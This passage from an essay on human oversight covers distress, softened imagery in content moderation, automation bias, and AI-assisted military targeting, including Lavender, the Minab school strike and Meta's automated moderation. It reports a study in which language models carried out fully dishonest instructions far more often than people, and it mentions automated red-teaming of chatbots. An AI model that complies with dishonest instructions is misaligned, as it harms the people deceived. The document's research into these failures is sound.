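A medium fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points and a strong one by about 27. When people could adjust the blur, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the plain images, and the work took no longer. The simplest explanation is that the fixed blurs hid details people needed, since accuracy recovered when they could reveal them.

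Adjustable blur had some emotional benefits. Of those who hovered to reveal parts of the image, 18% agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw plain images. But the figure was 51% among those who had to click to reveal each area, even though their images started out just as blurred. Some of what people call exhaustion is evidently irritation with the tool. The slider improved positive mood, but no design changed negative mood. Das and colleagues used fairly clear examples and let workers apply their own judgement, so the experiment can't show how blur affects someone applying a detailed policy to a doubtful image.

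Newer filters redraw an image instead of obscuring it. For *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery Using AI Filters* (2023), Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues showed five kinds of filtered image to 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that turned a photograph into a black-and-white drawing reduced negative feelings by 30%, and 104 of the 107 could still describe the scene. One participant noticed that a person standing near a dead man wore flip-flops, and inferred that this person was not a soldier. An ordinary blur reduced negative feelings by 26%, but only seven people could tell what the picture showed.

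Each filter had a different test image in this comparison, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. When the researchers applied all five filters to the same four images, people rated the drawings least disturbing, at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 3.0 for full blur and 3.4 for partial blur, which hid only the gruesome part. Yet they said they would use partial blur most at work. They seem to have valued keeping the rest of the picture intact more than their own comfort. Several said they would eventually have to look at the original anyway.

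Sarridis and colleagues didn't ask participants whether an image should stay online. Describing a scene is easier than applying a rule to it, since a drawing may show clearly that a man is lying on the ground but not whether the liquid beside him is blood. A filter can also add to the distress. One participant who saw an injured person through a filter that imitates a painting found the picture disturbing because it was unclear.

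Softening may work differently for video. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports experiments with six techniques for people who moderate videos. Turning the footage into a cartoon reduced negative emotions, and so did showing positive videos in between. Positive videos can improve a reviewer's mood without hiding anything in the material, but they may not work for everyone. McDonough and colleagues cite a study in which looking at pictures of things like baby animals during breaks made experienced moderators more stressed.

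### Blur and greyscale may not calm anyone

Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues report the largest of these tests in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026). In the first of two experiments, they randomly assigned 309 people to see 32 images unaltered, blurred or in greyscale. Most of the images showed disturbing things such as dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. The participants decided whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's. Afterwards they read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

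Neither blurring the images nor showing them in greyscale helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and the softened images came back to mind about as often as the unaltered ones. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which could have cancelled out the benefit of not seeing them. Lewitzka and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

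Real moderators can often choose whether to soften an image, so the second experiment gave 365 people that choice. Only 14% chose blur and 16% greyscale. Half of those who chose unaltered images said they wanted to decide accurately. Softening again had no measurable benefit, and the people who chose it found their unwanted memories more distressing. This may only mean that sensitive people were more likely to choose softening. But like the people who read paraphrased comments, they generally believed it had helped. A company that asked moderators whether its shielding tools made them feel protected would probably overestimate how well the tools worked.

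These results conflict with the more hopeful ones partly because the experiments were designed differently. In the Google study and the filter study, the same people saw both softened and original images and could compare them. In the first experiment by Lewitzka and colleagues, each person saw only one kind. That is a fairer test of whether softening works by itself, but it covered only a fixed blur and a plain greyscale, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from blur that reviewers can adjust for each image.

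The experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues provide much less evidence about accuracy. Every group judged an average of between 13.4 and 13.7 of the 14 clear violations correctly. But in the first experiment, the researchers had already excluded 40 people for misjudging any of the eight harmless images and 15 for misjudging more than three of the 14 clear violations. If blur caused some of those errors, the exclusions hid it. The researchers had also replaced or adjusted any blurred image that people in a pilot test couldn't identify. These choices were sensible for a study of mood, but they made the experiments unlikely to show mistakes caused by blur.

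### Calming the reviewer

A better test of the signal argument would leave the material unchanged and calm the viewer. Imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen could have calmed people, but it didn't in the experiment by McDonough and colleagues. It did make their unwanted memories less vivid, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.6. The glass didn't make the images feel further away, perhaps because they were already on a screen.

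Other ways of stepping back do reduce emotion. McDonough and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 studies in which viewing a situation from a distance, for instance as an outsider would, reduced people's emotions by about half a standard deviation on average. An employer could teach moderators to do this, so it matters whether calm people judge differently.

They do, according to Feinberg, Willer and colleagues (2012), in *Liberating Reason From the Passions*. The experiments used stories about disgusting acts that apparently hurt nobody. People who habitually reinterpret upsetting situations to calm themselves were less likely to condemn these acts. In the last of three studies, some participants practised this technique while watching an emotional film and others just watched it. Those who had practised it then reacted less strongly to the stories, which led them to condemn the acts less.

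This is the clearest evidence here that reducing an emotion can change a moral judgement. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the cases. If the acts are harmless, condemning them is a mistake, and calm people make it less often. But a study with only harmless acts can't show how many real wrongs calm people would let through. They may have become better at telling harmful acts from harmless ones, or just less willing to condemn anything. Better discrimination would be very useful to a moderator whose rules ban cruelty but allow surgery, while a general reluctance to condemn could be dangerous because the moderator might let cruelty through.

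Effron's experiments give some reason for optimism, because telling people to rely on reason stopped repetition from making them more lenient. Deliberate reasoning seems to make judgements depend less on the strength of a feeling, which helps when the feeling is misplaced or has faded. Neither set of experiments tested people applying a written policy.

### Routine cases and difficult ones

The evidence on softening counts against the strong claim that oversight depends on distress, at least for routine moderation. People identified hate speech about as well when they couldn't see the insults, and Google's moderators still caught the most extreme images when they viewed them in greyscale. Moderators who know the rule and can check the original when necessary seem able to work from a softened version.

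These studies don't settle the weaker claim that distress helps reviewers catch a few cases they would otherwise miss. None of them reduced distress by a measured amount, kept all the information in place and then counted mistakes on difficult cases. Where accuracy held up, negative mood had usually not improved, so the supposedly helpful distress may still have been present. Most participants were also given a definition or a list of categories, so the studies provide little evidence about wrongs that no rule yet describes.

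Testing the weaker claim would require far more people. In Park and colleagues' control group, recall had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 490 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop in recall. It would need fewer if each person judged some cases calmly and others not.

### Decisions that depend on severity

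Many reviewers also have to decide how bad something is. A moderator may choose between a warning label and removal, set the length of a suspension, send a case to a specialist or recommend telling the police. Red-teamers record how much harm a model's output could do. The fall in severity ratings matters much more for these decisions than for deciding whether to delete something.

Suppose a company sends a comment to a specialist when its perceived severity is above 4.5. Under the same assumptions, 29% of the hateful comments would go to the specialist if moderators read the original wording, but only 20% if they read paraphrases. The moderators could delete as many comments as before while passing on almost a third fewer, and a company that checked only deletions wouldn't notice the drop.

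Nobody knows which ratings were right, because the comments came with labels for hatefulness but no correct severity scores. The control group may have overreacted to crude language. A polite message that gives a time and a place can be more dangerous than a string of insults, and someone less upset by the insults may be better at seeing that. But a specialist would need to know whom the writer is threatening, and covering the target would hide that.

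Giving reviewers the option to see the original may not be enough. The group that could click to see the original wording still gave an average rating of 3.58, almost the same as the group that never saw who the targets were. If severity decides what happens next, the company should make reviewers open the original before they rate it. Reviewers would then have to read the worst wording only in cases that might need more than deletion.

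## What happens to unease when a machine proposes the decision?

Even when nothing softens the material, a reviewer must decide whether to trust their unease or the machine's advice when the two conflict. If reviewers usually trust the machine, their unease will prevent few errors, no matter how accurate that unease is.

### How automation bias works

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice when one's own information should lead one to reject it. Deferring isn't always a bias, because a reviewer who defers to software with a much better record than their own will usually make fewer mistakes.

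The weight unease deserves depends on how often the machine is wrong. The hypothetical reviewer of 10,000 decisions felt uneasy about 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Suppose a machine now proposes the decisions, and 60% of its errors still cause unease.

| Share of the machine's proposals that are wrong | Chance that a proposal causing unease is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% |
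| 1 in 100 | 10.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |

The reviewer feels the same unease in every row. Someone who thinks the machine errs once in a thousand proposals has some excuse for approving despite that unease, at least when a mistake would do little damage. But if the machine actually errs once in ten, they are ignoring unease that is right more than half the time.

Several things can lead a reviewer to make this mistake. An officer might open a file in which software has already proposed a building as a naval target. Because of the proposal, they read the file for signs of a naval base and may not look for signs of anything else. They also check less because the software is usually right, and may never open the recent photograph that would have made them uneasy.

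If something about a proposed target bothers reviewers, they have to explain why the software missed it, and the easiest explanation is that they are wrong. Approving the target may take one click, while rejecting it may take a written reason and an argument with a superior. If they don't learn what the missile hit, they may trust the software a little more after each mistaken approval.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured two of these effects. They asked 80 students to watch the gauges in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time, even though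 the researchers had told them that the gauges were always correct.

In the first case, the students probably felt no unease, because they hadn't noticed anything. In the second, some of them may have seen the conflict and gone along with the aid anyway. A company or an army would need different remedies for these two failures. Making people look would help with the first, but the second requires people to trust what they see over the aid.

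Experts are also prone to following a machine's bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience made nurses' worry and paediatricians' gut feelings more accurate, and it also seems to help people resist bad advice, but even the most experienced radiologists often followed it.

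### Overruling oneself on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also defer to a machine when a mistake would mean killing civilians. Participants flew a simulated drone over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian ally symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

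A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Participants answered a second time and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In fact it wasn't analysing the images, and it disagreed with half of the answers at random.

To get participants to take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They also told them that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The first experiment took place in a laboratory and the second online.

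| | 135 students in the laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, a student who ignored it would have stayed at about 72% accuracy, and one who always obeyed it would have ended at about 28%. The online participants did worse than chance after a disagreement.

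People still gave way to the machine more often than not after seeing the pictures of children. But because every participant saw the pictures, the experiments can't show whether they made people more careful.

Many participants followed the robot's advice without being convinced by it. Students who reversed their answers rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 before they heard the robot and 48 afterwards. If unease works in the same way, a machine's advice may leave the feeling in place but stop it from affecting the decision. Someone who asked reviewers how they felt would then find plenty of doubt, and might wrongly conclude that it was still influencing their decisions.

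When the robot agreed, by contrast, participants who kept their answers became about 16 points more confident, even though it agreed or disagreed at random. A machine's agreement could similarly remove a reviewer's well-founded doubt about their own decision.

Participants who first identified a target as an enemy were more likely to change their minds than those who first identified it as civilian. Their estimated odds of reversing the identification were about 1.6 times as high, and their odds of going against their first answer when deciding whether to fire were more than twice as high.

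Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to simulate killing, and suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back. This is evidence that people keep some restraint when a machine advises them, but not that the reluctance helped them tell enemies from civilians, because it favoured sparing the target whether the robot was right or wrong. The researchers also did not measure emotions during the task, so participants may have dreaded killing civilians or may simply have thought it the worse mistake.

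The task mainly tested memory, which limits what it can show about distress. Participants had to remember a symbol, and nothing about the people on the ground could make one target feel more wrong than another, whereas a real file might show a playground. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might defer just as often to a colleague. Most participants had presumably never approved a real target.

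Two details make the results more worrying for real targeting. First, the robot's appearance hardly mattered. Online participants reversed their identifications 68% of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65% of the time when a machine only displayed its answer in a text box, which is closer to what targeting software looks like. Second, participants had to commit to an answer before they learned the robot's. Designers often recommend this to protect against automation bias, but it wasn't enough here.

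### Whose decision is it?

Machine advice may also make reviewers feel that the decision isn't theirs. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone faced a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and participants had seven seconds to choose a response or reject every option. Software greyed out any of the six possible responses that it classed as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group.

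In the last video, the drone crashed whatever participants did. Those who had only one option then felt less morally responsible than the others, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The one-option group didn't hold the company that built the software more responsible than the other groups did, so some of the responsibility seems to have disappeared rather than moved to the company.

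This matters for the design of approval screens. People given one option could still reject it, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. In this experiment, though, rejecting the option couldn't save the drone. An officer who can approve or reject a proposed target is in a similar position, except that rejecting a target can save lives. If the officer has no time to investigate and no alternative to suggest, approval may feel like the only real option.

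Faas and colleagues didn't measure distress. But people usually feel guilty about things they think they have done, so an officer who doesn't feel responsible for a strike will probably feel less guilt about it. Distress would then be both a weaker restraint and a lighter burden on the people who authorise harm. The officer may still be just as good at spotting a mistake, since a person can notice that something is wrong without thinking it is their fault.

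The restriction also helped people save more drones, because the one option the software left them was always right in the first nine videos. If software is that reliable, a designer could reasonably accept that people feel somewhat less responsible. But then the person contributes nothing, and if the software does err, they can't choose another option because the software's operator has removed the rest.

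Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when a machine acts for them. In one task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. When they gave a machine explicit rules, about 75% were honest. When they only set the machine a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than 20% were honest.

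Someone who sets a goal can profit from a lie without asking for one. This suggests that people's discomfort about cheating depends partly on having to spell out what they want. In targeting, the closest parallel is a commander who sets the rules, for example by deciding how strong the evidence must be before software puts a person on a list. The commander never has to say which innocent people should die, although a looser rule will kill more of them.

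Köbis and colleagues also had people and language models carry out the instructions. When the instructions were fully dishonest, the models followed them far more often than the people, even though the people would have earned money by complying. People can therefore provide restraint that a machine lacks, which is a large part of the case for keeping them in a chain of command. But the stakes were small, and the researchers didn't establish that the people who refused were distressed. Those people may just have believed that cheating was wrong.

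### Distance and drone crews

Machines can also put physical distance between a person and the harm they cause. In *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017), Rutchick and colleagues asked people to operate a machine that supposedly killed ladybirds. The machine harmed none, but people who thought they were killing the insects remotely tried to kill more of them than people in the same room did.

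Drone crews often feel a good deal about killing their targets, even though they may be thousands of kilometres away. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2018) interviewed 111 members of American drone crews for *Emotional reactions to killing in remotely piloted aircraft crewmembers during and following weapon strikes*, and many described negative feelings about the killing. Some described positive feelings too, for example about protecting troops on the ground.

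Most of these reactions don't develop into an illness. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014), an earlier survey by Chappelle and colleagues, found that 4.3% of 1,084 American drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The true figure may be higher, because aircrew can be reluctant to admit symptoms that might stop them flying. Still, the low rate of disorder that Heller cites is compatible with widespread distress.

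The two findings make sense together if distress depends more on what people see than on how far away they are. A drone crew may watch a man for days, see him with his children, and then watch what the missile does to him. The crew sees far more of him than an officer who approves his name from a list, even if the officer is much closer. Cameras can restore some of the distress that distance would otherwise remove, but target lists contain too little about the people on them to do the same.

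But seeing people doesn't ensure that crews judge them correctly. In February 2010, an American drone crew followed three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan for hours. According to David Cloud's *Anatomy of an Afghan war tragedy* (2011), an investigation for the Los Angeles Times, analysts watching the same video reported seeing at least one child, but the crew doubted this and kept looking for evidence that the passengers were fighters. Helicopters then attacked the convoy. The passengers were civilians, and 15 to 23 of them died, depending on the count.

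No software proposed that target. The crew could see the people and were as capable of pity as anyone, but they had already decided what they were looking at. Some of the effects of automation bias can therefore occur without a machine, when a colleague suggests the answer first or the reviewer already expects it.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegations about unease and machine advice in war concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

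One officer described spending "20 seconds" on each target, about as long as moderators in India spend on a post, and handling dozens a day. According to the sources, the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

A check like that can catch very few errors. The officers said they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be about 3,700 people if the rate held for everyone it marked. Most of those wrongly marked were presumably men with a loose connection to a militant group, or with the same name or phone as a militant, and the check would have passed all of them. At an error rate of one in ten, even fairly weak unease would have been worth following up, but an officer with 20 seconds has little chance of feeling any and no time to investigate it.

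The Guardian, which reported the same testimony, quoted an officer who, like everyone there, had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. "The machine did it coldly", the officer said, and this "made it easier". The officer also had more trust in a statistical system than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

The remark can support either side of the dispute over dispassionate weapons, because Lavender could have reduced the influence of both rage and pity. Whether this led to fewer deaths or more would depend on which had been stronger, and in the weeks after the attack it may well have been rage.

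The machine's influence is also hard to separate from that of the army's commanders. Abraham's sources said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks, and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders. People chose those limits, and an officer working from a hand-compiled list would have had to apply them too. But without the software, the army probably couldn't have produced so many targets.

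The army denied the central claims. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute about what Lavender did, because the officers are anonymous and the army hasn't released the records. But both accounts of the review's quality could be true. An army can require analysts to examine every target independently, and an analyst can comply in 20 seconds. To find out whether the rule worked, investigators would need to know how often analysts rejected proposed targets and how many approved targets later turned out to be wrong.

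### A school marked as a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A preliminary American military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible.

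The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, it was fenced off from the base and given three public entrances, a sports field and walls decorated in blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed it as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that listing to produce the strike coordinates without checking that it was up to date.

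An officer who had only this listing would have seen a naval building next to other naval buildings. The listing didn't mention schoolchildren, so it couldn't have prompted pity for them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly concludes that reviewers who didn't compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the target.

An analyst had flagged the change in 2019, however, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

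The analyst looked closely at a place and saw that it was different, as a defender of human review would want, and there is no sign that distress played any part. The military then lost the information because two computer systems weren't connected, and stronger feelings among the approving officers could not have fixed that.

Later reporting suggests that the reviewers did have something to react to. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings appeared in the platform the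 Pentagon uses to develop targets.

A warning about the age of some data is a good reason for unease, even though it won't horrify anyone, because it means the file may be wrong in ways the reviewer can't identify from the warning. If CNN's sources are right, at least some of the people responsible had that reason and went ahead. They seem to have failed more because they decided that checking would take too long than because they felt too little distress.

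Anyone who had followed up the warning could have found the school, which had been online for years and whose painted walls and sports field were visible in publicly available satellite images. Just Security argues that striking a fixed building based on such old data, when the correction was so easy to find, is hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. A recent picture of the school might well have disturbed an officer, and that distress could have added urgency, but it wouldn't have been needed to identify the building because the picture itself would have shown the mistake.

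The approving officers also saw much less than a drone crew would have. The weapons were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that warships fire from far away, and their launch crews don't normally watch the target for hours beforehand. According to Airwars, a surviving teacher told reporters that the second missile arrived less than a minute after the first. That left almost no time for anyone watching to see children running out and call off another strike, even if the military had been able to stop the missile in flight.

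### What AI did at Minab

The campaign relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

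Nobody outside the military can say with confidence what the software contributed to this strike. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, and officials said an AI error was unlikely. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. It also reported that Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

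By October, the reported account of the strike had changed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources had taken part in the military's internal review. The sources said that the old label was still in the records, that Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

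If this is accurate, software passed on a human mistake and made it look more credible. An officer who sees an old entry in a database may wonder when somebody last checked it, but the same entry at the top of a list of recommendations looks like a fresh analysis, even if the software only copied it. The officer may then count the database and the recommendation as two sources that agree, when the recommendation only repeats the database. This is worse than what the random robot did in the experiments, because the robot disagreed with people half the time.

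The military can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Old data and poor checks can therefore explain much of what happened at Minab, and the remaining question is how much Maven contributed.

Speed is the most plausible answer. Bloomberg's sources said Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an estimate that AI tools can turn hours or even days of work into seconds. The time saved could have gone into checking. At one hour per target, 125 officers could check a thousand targets in one eight-hour shift, which is a lot of people but not impossible for a campaign of this size. At 20 seconds per target, one officer could approve all of them in under six hours.

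Commanders apparently used the speed to strike more targets instead. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused pace and scale with victory. The Pentagon had also chosen to cut the staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm, and Bloomberg reported that none of them assessed the school before the strike.

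The public lacks several facts that would help show whether better human review could have prevented the strike. It is unclear whether anyone looked at a recent image of the building, or whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. No one has reported whether an officer felt uneasy about the target and approved it anyway, the detail that matters most for the signal argument.

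The Pentagon's inquiry might answer some of this, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Cohen reports that by early July the military hadn't ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the intelligence on a strike. One American official said that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Others who were still choosing targets in Iran couldn't use those findings to learn which kinds of file should have worried them.

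## What do human reviewers catch that automated review misses?

Removing human reviewers altogether would end automation bias, since nobody would be left to defer to the software, but it would also remove whatever people notice and software misses. Distress may help reviewers notice some of these things. They may also catch errors because they know the slang, have years of training, or make different mistakes from the software. If those reasons explain most of the human advantage, a company could protect its reviewers from distress and keep the advantage.

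### Meta's case for automation

In early tests, Meta's AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details. No review team had caught these attempts. User reports of accounts impersonating famous people fell by 80%.

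By November 2026, Meta said that its automated review made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, on average. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, automated review has better sensitivity, not just a lower threshold. With the same improvements, the hypothetical reviewer who caught 84 of 100 wrong cases and raised 143 false alarms would catch about 92 and raise about 124.

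People still supply the standard for these tests. Meta compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and heise online reports that the models learned partly from human decisions on appeals. A model that beats the average moderator may be reproducing the judgement of a better one, including whatever feelings contributed to that judgement. But it can't reproduce that moderator's reaction to something the moderator never saw. As Meta employs fewer reviewers, later models will have fewer new human decisions to learn from.

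Meta's examples also mostly involve scams, impersonation and solicitation, which rarely horrify anyone. Distress would have done little to help reviewers judge those cases, so the software's success on them doesn't show that distress is useless for judging cruelty or threats. Meta gives no such comparison for graphic violence or hate speech.

Meta's overall figures show no collapse in accuracy. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. Meta's earlier figures were more than 90% and more than 87%. Nudity became rarer on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models. Violent and graphic content became more common, by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram. Meta attributes this to real-world events, which is plausible for a half-year that included the war in Iran. But the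 figures don't separate human decisions from automated ones, so outsiders can't tell whether automation contributed.

### An average can hide the hard cases

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises a Guardian report in which Meta employees said the company's moderation AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and removes posts that should stay up. Meta denied that its moderation is dysfunctional and pointed to its test results.

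The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, take a position in between. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the chance to spare reviewers the worst material and to remove fewer posts by mistake, but warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Meta says its newer systems can follow slang, emoji and regional code words. The co-chairs urged it to publish its test results, which would help show whether they can.

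Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose 500 of every 10,000 posts reviewed depend on irony, dialect or local politics.

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 routine posts | 760 | 570 |
| 500 posts that need context | 80 | 160 |
| All posts | 840 | 730 |

In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on the difficult posts. Employees who mostly deal with difficult posts would see it perform much worse, even though the company's average would still be accurate.

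None of these complaints is about the software's lack of feeling. To know that a compliment is sarcastic, a moderator has to know who is speaking and to whom. A moderator can't learn that from pity or disgust, though those feelings might make them care enough to find out.

### A deepfake that nobody prioritised

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video in which a Scottish councillor appeared to excuse rapes by refugees. The councillor and one other person reported it. Meta's systems didn't prioritise the video for human review, and it stayed up, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). In September 2026 the Oversight Board overruled Meta. Its decision, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), classes the video as hate speech against refugees. The Board thought the video was probably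 AI-generated, because the sound didn't quite match the councillor's face.

A hurried moderator could have missed that too. The councillor was presumably upset, but her report was valuable because she knew better than anyone what she had and hadn't said. The software's most consequential mistake may have been its ranking, because moderators can't notice a mismatch in a video they never open.

Appeals should catch such mistakes, but the rate at which a company reverses its decisions is hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the original decisions were good, that users gave up, or that whoever heard the appeal repeated the error. Meta's headline figures for 2026 give no reversal rates for human and automated decisions, which would allow a rough comparison of the two. One Meta employee told the Guardian that it had become much harder for users to reach someone who could help with a nuanced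 case.

### Why a worse reviewer can be a better check

Suppose software misses 10 of 100 harmful posts. A second model misses only 8, but 7 of those are among the same 10 because both models learned from similar data, so running both would leave 7 posts undetected. A human reviewer misses 20 of the 100, but for reasons unrelated to the software's, and so would miss only about 2 of the software's 10. The person is therefore the best second check on the software, despite being less accurate than either model. If either the person or the software can have a post removed, there will also be more false alarms than with the software alone.

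Emotion could help explain why people's mistakes differ from a model's, but so could a different upbringing or language. Whatever the reason, human review adds less if the reviewer sees the model's recommendation first, or sees only the posts the model selects.

Meta's measurements may be losing this kind of independence as well. Companies estimate how much harmful content gets through by labelling a sample of what users see. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that AI will now help with that measurement. If the AI that labels the sample misses some of the same content as the AI that moderates, the estimate will leave that content out. The standard that human reviewers apply can also change. The same report attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the sample.

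Software can also make many mistakes at once, while a tired moderator makes them one post at a time. In late 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

### Playing the abuser and the victim

The case for sparing people is stronger in red-teaming, because testers take part in simulated harm instead of only watching. Pendse and colleagues cite studies of American veterans in which those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have similar problems.

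Pendse and colleagues offer two explanations. One is moral injury, the guilt and shame that follow when someone does, witnesses or fails to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs. The other is the gap between who someone wants to be and how they have just acted. A tester writing as a stalker knows the target doesn't exist, but still has to work out what a stalker would say. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and constant watchfulness. Many can't talk about the work because their employers want them to keep any weaknesses they find confidential.

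Playing a victim is hard in a different way, because the tester writes as someone who is suicidal or under attack and receives a harmful reply addressed to them. Developers also want testers from the groups that a model might insult, because outsiders may not recognise the insult. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to draw on their own marginalisation can easily become transactional.

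The experience that helps such testers recognise an insult also makes it hurt. If the most distressed testers find the most problems, that experience could explain both their distress and their success, though a manager might conclude that the distress itself helps them find problems.

### What laboratories automated

Cost was an early reason to automate red-teaming. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that paying people to write test questions limits how many questions a developer can try and how varied they are. They had one language model write questions for a chatbot. A classifier, a program trained on examples that people had labelled, then found tens of thousands of offensive replies.

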